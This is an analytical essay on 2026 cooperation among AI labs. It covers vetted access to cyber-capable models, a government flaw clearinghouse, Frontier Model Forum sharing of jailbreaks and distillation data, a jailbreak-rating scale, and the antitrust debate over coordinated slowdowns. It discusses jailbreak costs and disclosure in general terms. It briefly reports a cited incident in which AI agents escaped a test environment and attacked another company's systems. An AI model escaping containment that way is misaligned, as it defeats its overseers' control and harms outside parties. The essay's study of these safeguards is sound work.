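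The head start that restricted access gives defenders is probably worth less in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it. A biologist who learns how someone might alter a virus has no equally quick fix, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute. Biodefence work can still use the extra months, but it needs more of them than cybersecurity does.

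### Who gains and who waits

The critics' main complaint is that the labs also choose winners among security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage used to come from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to the preview. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, all large sellers of security products, are both Glasswing launch partners and Daybreak partners. Some critics also claim that Glasswing restrains trade, which is a question for antitrust law.

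Admission is also good publicity. Lagonsin's *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (2026) reported that the security company ArmorCode had joined Anthropic's verification scheme in August. The lobbying and publicity are evidence of what companies expect to gain, but they don't show that members have taken customers from companies without access. In June, Axios left open whether members would produce things that others couldn't match.

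The evidence that smaller defenders waited is firmer. Glasswing's large companies had Mythos Preview in April, but independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model until October. By then, downloadable models could match some of the preview's capabilities. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier of the new programme without reapplying for the models they already used.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies it vets. On August 21 it began running Claude Security, its own service for finding flaws in customers' code, on Mythos 5. It was working with selected partners to build the model into their products. In October, though, other companies could still apply only to offer services run by their own staff, not to sell products with the model built in. Applications have since opened for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers.

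Anthropic's safety argument for these limits is reasonable, because someone who receives only a suggested repair can't easily steer the model towards writing an attack. A small hospital could therefore benefit from Mythos through a security product without passing any checks itself, which spreads the protection widely and quickly. But the hospital would pay a company that Anthropic has admitted, so the route that best protects small defenders also favours the sellers Anthropic chose.

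Some waiting is unavoidable for the checks to work. In an invented example, 10,000 people apply and 20 of them are attackers. Checks that catch 95% of attackers and wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants would admit one attacker on average and turn away 998 defenders. Stricter checks that catch 99% but refuse 40% of honest applicants would admit an attacker in about one round out of five and turn away 3,992 defenders. The stricter checks admit 0.8 fewer attackers on average but turn away 2,994 more defenders, so they are worth it only if admitting one attacker does more damage than excluding roughly 3,700 defenders. That may be true for exploits against power grids but is much less likely for ordinary malware analysis. Anthropic's tiers follow this reasoning, with quick checks for Defense Access and slow ones for the most dangerous work.

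The calculation also assumes that a refusal keeps the attacker out. But someone Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI, so vetting, too, is only as strong as it is at the least strict lab.

### Gold Eagle

A company outside these programmes can still benefit if members pass on the flaws they find. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software flaws and coordinates repairs (White House, 2026). President Trump had ordered it in June. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together.

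AI companies were finding flaws faster than anyone could handle them, and several companies could waste effort on the same flaw. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said the clearinghouse's aim was to "deconflict and make sure resources are not being wasted". At the clearinghouse, engineers from government and industry confirm that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and work on a repair.

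National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes Gold Eagle as voluntary, with no compulsory reporting. The scheme also can't order a company to fix a flaw, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The White House would not name the participants, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that Anthropic has said it will take part.

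Anyone can report a software flaw through VINCE, an online system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that reporters can stay anonymous or give their details and join the discussion with the software's maker. VINCE then publishes the flaw and the suggested repair, which helps small defenders who belong to no programme, provided a repair is available by then.

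Companies may still hesitate to report. At launch, the government had not said which agency would run daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The main legal protections for companies that share such information come from a 2015 law and were authorised only until September 30, 2026. Industry also has its own schemes, including Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and Athena, from the security company Chainguard and its partners. If someone reports a finding to only one scheme, the others could duplicate the work.

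A lab loses little by reporting a flaw in someone else's software, because it shares one result and keeps the model that found it. The lab may even win customers by showing what its model can find. Reporting a jailbreak is more awkward because it exposes a weakness in the lab's own product. Jailbreaks also fall outside Gold Eagle's announced purpose, which covers only flaws in software.

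## Sharing inside a closed group of labs

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel that labs can use to tell each other about jailbreaks. In March 2025, all six of its member companies signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. Other arrangements between labs have followed, but this one has the longest record.

### What the 2025 agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and members can share what they know about who is behind an attempt and how it works. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as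 helping to make a biological weapon.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a jailbreak can keep it to itself. The exchanges are confidential, and the Frontier Model Forum designed them to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows members to use what they receive only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. That limit would be hard to enforce for information about capabilities of concern, because a lab that learns what a rival's model can do also learns that the capability is possible, and its researchers can't forget that when they return to their own work.

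The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, says members had exchanged information in all three categories, including "jailbreak repositories" and "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum didn't publish how many jailbreaks members had shared, which companies supplied them or how long the fixes took. It has since said the exchange led to concrete improvements at member firms, but hasn't given an example that outsiders could check.

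### Warnings or safeguards?

The agreement mostly covers things that can go wrong with a safeguard. The table compares the parts of a safeguard with what the Forum has said about its channel.

| Part of a safeguard | Does the channel carry it? |
|---|---|
| Records of failures | Yes, including collections of jailbreaks |
| Intelligence about attackers | Yes, under "threats" |
| Written policy | Partly; members have drawn up guidance on how models should answer dual-use questions |
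| Test questions | Yes, datasets to go with that guidance |
| Method | Perhaps, if "enhanced safety protocols" means this |
| Training data, classifier weights, alarm thresholds | The Forum doesn't mention them |

The Forum has not explained what "enhanced safety protocols" are. They could be filter designs, or rules for how staff handle dangerous material. Four months later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that the channel carries information about capabilities, vulnerabilities and threat intelligence, and he didn't mention safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The channel therefore seems to carry mainly warnings, and the guidance on dual-use questions is the clearest exception.

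A warning can still help another lab build a safeguard. Suppose Anthropic finds a way of disguising virology questions that gets past its filter, and sends Google 50 examples. Google can try them on Gemini, write thousands of variations on the ones that work, and train its own classifier to catch them. The Forum's rules expressly allow members to generate training data this way to close known safety gaps. Google gets a better filter without seeing Anthropic's, and the two filters are less likely to have all the same weaknesses than if Google had copied Anthropic's.

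Competitors can also exchange warnings more easily. Anthropic would keep the labelled examples that make its filter precise, along with whatever commercial advantage it has from interrupting fewer biologists. But the recipient has to do most of the work of acting on a warning, and the agreement can't force it to.

Tests from the summer of 2026 suggest that this is a serious limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit FAR.AI, reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in each of four models. A universal jailbreak is one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would have to spend more than $14,000. Finding them cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 across every field tested, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

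xAI isn't a member of the Forum, but Google is, and it had been able to receive warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI for sixteen months. FAR.AI also found that every weakness belonged to a known type of attack with an existing defence, and that some of the working jailbreaks used pieces anyone could find on public forums. Lack of information was probably not Google's main problem. The gap might have been even wider without the agreement, since nobody ran the same test before it.

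### Sharing data about copying

In April 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg story in Hindustan Times, reported that the three companies were also using the Forum's channel to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Labs do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own products. It is adversarial when a competitor does it without permission, usually by sending the teacher huge numbers of requests.

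US officials estimate that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an anonymous source who spoke to Bloomberg. The labs therefore have a commercial reason to stop it. They also give a safety reason, which Meserole put to Congress. A distilled model acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities without a filter.

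The three labs have a real safety reason to stop distillation. If it shortens the time defenders have to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up, stopping it gives them longer. But the labs had not shown how much of the Chinese models' progress depends on distillation, so outsiders could not estimate how many extra weeks their cooperation gave defenders.

Financial incentives alone would also explain why labs cooperate here. Suppose distillation costs the industry $3 billion a year and pooling data prevents a tenth of it. The labs would save $300 million a year, twice what lab A would gain in the earlier example by giving its bioweapons safeguards to lab C. Lab A also risked losing customers to C, whereas telling Google which accounts look like a distiller's doesn't help Google sell anything.

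This doesn't make the safety argument a pretext. One way to test the argument is to look at which developers the labs leave out. A lab worried only about safety would want every developer of a strong model, inside or outside the Forum, to recognise distillers, because a distiller blocked by one lab can go to another. That seems to have happened even among members. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers turned to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI became stricter. Google was part of the exchange but was apparently still easier to copy from.

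Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on September 30 that OpenAI had accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of wide-scale distillation. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct attempts may be fairly simple to block, but that developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Sharing lists of suspicious accounts does little to stop such purchases, because the people who had the conversations may be ordinary customers.

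Bloomberg's sources said that doubts about antitrust law were limiting even this exchange. The labs were unsure how much they could tell each other, although their commercial interests were aligned and the government was encouraging them.

### Testing biology together

Labs can also share the cost of finding out how dangerous their models are. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, paid for a large laboratory trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. The tasks used safe materials and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half of the participants could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic,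 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could explain the difference. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

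Because so few people finished, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The results are consistent with AI users succeeding at anywhere from a quarter to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. The models tested are also well over a year old. The study found little danger in its funders' products, which warrants some suspicion, although Hong and colleagues registered their plan in advance and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

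This is still a good use of a closed group, because one trial gave three labs results that each would otherwise have had to pay for. The public could also read the results after independent experts had checked them for dangerous details. The trial measured what the models can do, and therefore how much a biology safeguard has to hold back, without testing any lab's filters or revealing how they work.

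The Frontier Model Forum has also funded shared sets of test questions. Its *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, which SecureBio wrote and made available to safety teams, regulators and academics. Another set has about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria. An outsider can use common questions to compare labs that would otherwise each choose their own test.

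The sums are small. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations in nearly three years. An even split of $10 million among six members would be less than $2 million each.

### The September talks and the White House accord

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Lehane said the three didn't need an antitrust exemption to coordinate, and compared their work to cooperation among airlines. He didn't announce an agreement, and the other two companies didn't reply to questions.

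Two weeks later, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, each company should have four layers of control under the accord: monitoring of its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones; an internal team to check that the monitoring works; an outside auditor to check it again; and an independent board committee to see that problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

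The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't set a common testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits with safeguards of very different strength.

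| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Using what they receive only for safety and security; no duty to share |
| Distillation exchange, April 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Nothing announced beyond the Forum's agreement |
| Laboratory trial, 2025 | The Forum and Sentinel Bio | Paying for one study |
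| Talks, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Nothing announced |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Four layers of controls and regular meetings, without enforcement |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord gives them little means of doing so, because the auditors report to each company's own board. Anthropic, for example, has no right to read the findings about xAI.

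The accord brings in xAI, whose model was the cheapest to break in FAR.AI's tests, but leaves out two Forum members. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were among the other company heads who attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Only four companies belong to both groups, so neither covers all the American labs.

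In *AI #188*, Zvi reads the accord as permission for the labs to meet and agree on safety standards. That may be its most useful effect, given how nervous the labs' lawyers are.

The Forum has since published one concrete proposal for a standard, a common way to rate jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each jailbreak is scored from zero to three on each of four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to find, and how easy it is to use. The first two measure severity. The first question matters most, and a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero on it.

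A scale like this could have helped in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a jailbreak of Fable 5 was. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the jailbreak would have scored low. But under the same rule, ratings fall as unprotected models improve. A jailbreak that scores high today could score zero next year, even if no lab has fixed it, because attackers could get the same help from a downloaded model. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then.

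### Chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

Other industries have run schemes like these for decades, and the results differ widely.

The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the trade association promised to follow codes on pollution and plant safety, but in its early years the programme had no real sanctions for those that didn't. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies inside and outside the programme from 1987 to 1996 and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

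Later work found the same problem and one success. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership made a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than at similar non-member plants. Plants across the whole sample were cutting theirs by about 4% a year. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that membership made accidents about 69% less likely.

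One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, a voluntary group of AI labs should do well against distillation and the theft of model weights, which harm the labs directly, and worse on filters against biological weapons, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the labs. The Forum's record so far is too limited to confirm this, but the early cooperation on distillation is consistent with it.

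The institute that American nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island puts much more pressure on its members. It keeps each plant's grades from the public but shows the chief executives how they compare with each other. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how this embarrasses the laggards into improving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1980 and about 52 in 2007. The commission also tightened its own rules in that period, so the decline is not all due to the institute.

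Even this institute sometimes needed the regulator. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

The Forum has no inspectors and doesn't grade its members. A lab could ignore every jailbreak it received, and the others would find out only by testing its model themselves. FAR.AI's public ranking comes closer to what the nuclear institute does, although FAR.AI tests from outside and can't see a lab's internal records.

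Lehane's comparison with aviation is the most favorable of the three and has the strongest numbers behind it. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the government formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in the late 1990s to study accident data together and agree on fixes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) credits this work with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

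Pilots and air traffic controllers also report their own mistakes. The FAA tried to collect such reports itself in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which can't punish anyone and removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

AI labs lack that protection. A finding by Amazon's researchers most likely led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Both companies belong to the Forum, though there is no public sign that the finding passed through its channel. In a brief a month earlier, the Forum warned that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or lawsuits. It also advised governments against rules under which sharing a finding triggers a duty to report it. Aviation shows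 that such protection can work, but pilots get leniency only for honest mistakes, and airlines still need the FAA's permission to fly.

Airlines also have a motive that labs mostly lack, because the people a crash kills are their own passengers and crew.

### Who is outside

The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. xAI is the obvious candidate because it has a strong model with weak safeguards and has now agreed in the accord to meet with four of the Forum's members.

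Chinese labs are a harder case because the channel is partly directed against them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models. Members have good reason to withhold a collection of jailbreaks from a company they believe is copying them, because jailbreaks could help it extract answers that the filters would block. That reason doesn't apply to the rating scale, general advice on safeguards or a warning that a published Chinese model helps with a particular kind of attack. Moonshot can already read some of this, because the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published a technical report on the safeguards that members use or are researching, including their known limitations.

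Excluding Chinese labs from the group doesn't keep their models out of American products. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open models. A weakness in one of those models' safeguards can therefore reach US customers, and their suppliers may never have spoken to the lab that trained the model.

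Meta and OpenAI, both members, have released open-weight models. But a confidential channel can't reach everyone who modifies such a model, and a fix from the original developer helps only those who install it. Closed-group sharing suits a small number of labs that run their models on their own computers.

Academics and independent testers find many of the jailbreaks that the channel exists to share, yet only member firms can use it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that these researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find. Outsiders can find weaknesses that a good test missed. GPT-5.6 Sol had held up in FAR.AI's own tests, but a recent universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks. A researcher whose jailbreak works on five companies' models has to contact each company separately. The Forum could pass a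 single report to its members in confidence without exposing their commercial secrets, which would most help the labs that search least thoroughly for their own weaknesses.

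## Antitrust law and the charge of protecting incumbents

A closed group of labs is a private meeting of competitors, which antitrust law exists partly to police. US law usually lets rivals warn each other about a jailbreak, but it may forbid them to agree on prices, how much to sell or when to release a model, even for the sake of safety. A lab that wants to cooperate therefore has a legal reason to describe its safeguards as managing a shared risk. Critics ask whether the cooperation would also protect the largest companies from newcomers.

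The main statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds as illegal without further inquiry, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any gains to it. A company that misjudges whether an agreement is legal can face prosecution, and a customer or competitor that sues and wins collects three times its losses.

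### The 2014 statement and four exchanges

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, issued a joint statement on companies sharing information about cyberattacks. Their main conclusion was that "properly designed" sharing "is not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, 2014). The agencies reasoned that threat data is technical and limited, unlike prices, output or business plans, according to the Benton Institute's *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*. They also warned companies against using the exchange as "a cover to fix prices, allocate markets, or otherwise limit competition" (quoted in the National Law Review).

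The statement covers some of what AI labs might exchange. The table applies its reasoning to four cases.

| Exchange | What passes between the labs | How the 2014 reasoning applies |
|---|---|---|
| Record of an attack | The wording of a jailbreak, or the pattern of the accounts behind it | Fits well |
| Classifier's method | The design of a filter and how to train it | Probably fits, if the labs leave out costs and product plans |
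| Shared deployment threshold | A promise not to release a model whose safeguards fail a common test | Doesn't cover it, and a court would look at the details |
| Agreed delay | A promise that nobody will release a new model before a certain date | Doesn't cover it, and the promise resembles a limit on output |

If lab A sends lab C 50 prompts that got past its filter, C learns nothing about A's prices or plans. Account data needs more care because it can reveal who A's customers are and how much they buy, so A should share the pattern of misuse without the customer list. The statement was about cyberattacks, and a jailbreak that produces a virus protocol isn't obviously one. The same reasoning applies, but a cautious lawyer would notice that the statement doesn't clearly cover this case.

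A classifier's design is technical too, and according to Mondaq's commentary on the dispute, the agencies had defensive measures in mind, among other things. But a classifier's running cost is part of the cost of the product, and costs are on the list of sensitive subjects. Anthropic published the share of computing power its classifiers use, but two labs that privately compared their planned classifier spending for next year would face more antitrust risk.

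A shared release threshold is harder to defend under antitrust law. Suppose labs A, B and C agree not to release a model unless its safeguards stop 95% of attempts in a common test. If C's safeguards stop only 60%, the agreement protects the public but also takes C's product off the market. It would be legally safer for the labs to agree on the test, publish their scores and decide separately what to release. A common scale for rating jailbreaks, like the one the Frontier Model Forum has drafted, is legally safer for the same reason, as long as each lab decides for itself what to do about a high score.

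An agreement among labs to delay carries the most antitrust risk. A lab that waits three months by itself may lose customers to its rivals. If all the labs wait together, customers have nowhere better to go, so each lab loses much less business. A joint delay therefore appeals as much to a lab that wants a break from competition as to one worried about safety. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see such deals as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutory protections only partly cover them.

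A safety motive may not protect labs from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful. Labs could defend a common test by showing that it helps competition because buyers can compare products. Defending an agreement to wait on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be much closer to the engineers' argument.

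Cooperation on safeguards has also gone wrong. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over devices that reduce smog. The companies had shared their patents on the devices since the 1950s, and the government alleged that they had also agreed to install new ones only on a common date. They settled without admitting to such an agreement. Sharing patents can spread a good device quickly, but a common installation date removes each company's reason to develop a better one sooner. A minimum standard for AI safeguards would avoid this problem if every lab remained free to exceed it.

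### Who asked for an exemption

According to Felstead, Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 only for guidance on what cooperation existing antitrust law permits. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that by September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a waiver of the antitrust laws so that rival labs could discuss slowing down together. Within hours of his essay making that request, "We Must Pace the Frontier", OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each supported some version of the idea.

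The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* places the waiver in the second of three steps. Evaluators would first move into every frontier lab, then labs in democratic countries would agree on limits to their speed, and finally governments would try to reach an agreement with China. Amodei argues that AI now helps build its successors so quickly that safety work can't keep up. He also cites a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems.

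The waiver is mainly for the fourth exchange in the table. Labs don't need it to send each other jailbreaks. That may explain OpenAI's position. Altman backed a version of the proposal on September 12, and three days later the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it needed no waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. The two statements are consistent if OpenAI believes that joint testing is already legal and that a joint slowdown is a separate matter.

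Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that some AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

### "Moat-digging"

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", Mondaq reports. A moat is investors' term for whatever protects a business from competitors. According to NDTV Profit, he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and thinks the companies are asking for barriers to entry. He is worried about the combination, in which rules raise the cost of entering the market and an exemption lets the companies already in it coordinate.

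Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, similarly argued that existing law can deal with dangerous or unvetted products, and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thinks companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, also thinks the present framework leaves enough room for such collaboration. He pointed to the 2014 statement and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance.

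Kanter's second point seems right for jailbreaks and probably for filter designs. The first doesn't account for the weakest-link problem, because making lab A's model safe doesn't protect anyone from lab C's. But this problem is a better argument for sharing safeguards, or for a legal minimum that binds lab C, than for letting the two labs agree on release dates.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from a panel of antitrust specialists. Most sided with the officials in opposing an exemption, but many agreed with the labs on the need for clarity and wanted guidance or quick replies from the agencies about specific plans. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred guidance to a statute because it is easier to withdraw when the technology changes.

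The labs still have a reasonable complaint, because guidance settles only what the agencies themselves will prosecute. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) noted that the statement gave companies no safe harbour, and a private plaintiff could still sue. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can put labs off cooperating even if they would win, and Just Security makes a similar argument for legislation. However, the Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without any exemption, so the doubt has limited cooperation without preventing it.

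### Who pays for a common rule

Some smaller technology companies share Ferguson's suspicion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that they, lawmakers and regulators have questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies. Suppose a rule on filters, alarm reviews and outside tests costs every lab $50 million a year. A lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of it, and a newcomer with revenue of $200 million would spend 25%. If the big lab gave away a good filter that cut the newcomer's cost to $10 million, the newcomer would spend 5%. A big lab that supports the rule but withholds the filter gets the moat that Ferguson describes.

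The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the charge more bluntly. It argues that Amodei's plan would burden new companies most, and it questions the independence of the evaluators he favours. METR's funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That connection bears on METR's independence, but so does its later public finding, in November, that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating.

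Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) offers a more useful test. Anthropic gives up money, confidentiality and some freedom by promising to let evaluators in, so the promise is credible. Common standards and speed limits also bind competitors, so outsiders should look harder at who gains from them. By this test, a lab that publishes its classifier's design is making a commitment, while one that calls for a shared deployment threshold is making a demand on its competitors. The test isn't enough on its own, because managing a weakest-link risk requires binding the least careful lab. A selfish lab and a public-spirited one might ask for the same threshold, but they would probably behave differently when lab C asked for help in meeting it.

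### The complaint against Project Glasswing

Critics have also claimed that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to its strongest cyber model, restrains trade. A small security company outside the programme had to compete for months against Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which had a tool it couldn't get.

Anthropic's best reply is that US law generally lets a company choose its customers. The Supreme Court accepted this in the *Colgate* case of 1919, provided that the company decides independently and isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Anthropic also has a safety reason for its limits and faces competition from OpenAI, which sells similar access through Daybreak. The complaint would be much stronger if the launch partners had helped decide who else got access, since several of them compete with each other and with the companies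 left out. Organisations that wanted access lobbied Anthropic, which suggests Anthropic made the choice itself.

A joint admissions policy would be riskier, though labs have a safety reason to want one, since an applicant whom Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. The two companies could close that gap by agreeing not to sell to anyone either had rejected. But competitors who jointly refuse to deal with someone are boycotting them, and a legitimate penetration tester rejected by mistake could not buy from either company. If Anthropic instead told OpenAI that an applicant had used a forged registration document, and each company made its own decision, they would catch many of the same attackers with much less legal risk.

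### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a statutory exemption. A summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), argues that legal uncertainty discourages labs from working together on threat assessments, testing or safeguards. Their main public argument is Chinese espionage, but the bill covers much more. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk:

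- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or by companies they control
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of the ability to oversee an AI system or shut it down
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- weak protection against unauthorised access

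The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. First, companies could exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, data and staff. Lab A could therefore give C a finished classifier with its training examples and lend C the engineers to install it, so the exemption covers safeguards themselves as well as warnings about them. Second, companies could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI. They would first have to send the head of the antitrust division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval.

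All four exchanges in the table could qualify for the exemption. It permits a broad range of conduct, although its sponsors call it narrow and its list of purposes is fairly narrow.

A company that relies on the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and solely for security, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. A company that receives help must use it only for security and keep internal controls to ensure this. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop a scheme likely to increase the overall risk.

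The announcement from Sen. Jim Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill as explicitly prohibiting price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. In the bill's text, that prohibition applies only to the first kind of conduct, the exchange of information and assistance. A cartel disguised as a delay would still have to pass the exclusive-purpose test, but the drafters could easily extend the prohibition to both kinds of conduct.

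The wording also became more generous during the summer. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier version by Representative Bob Latta, protected the exchange of information for coordinating a delay and required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC. The July bill protects the agreements themselves and drops the notice to the FTC, whose chairman is the exemption's best-known critic.

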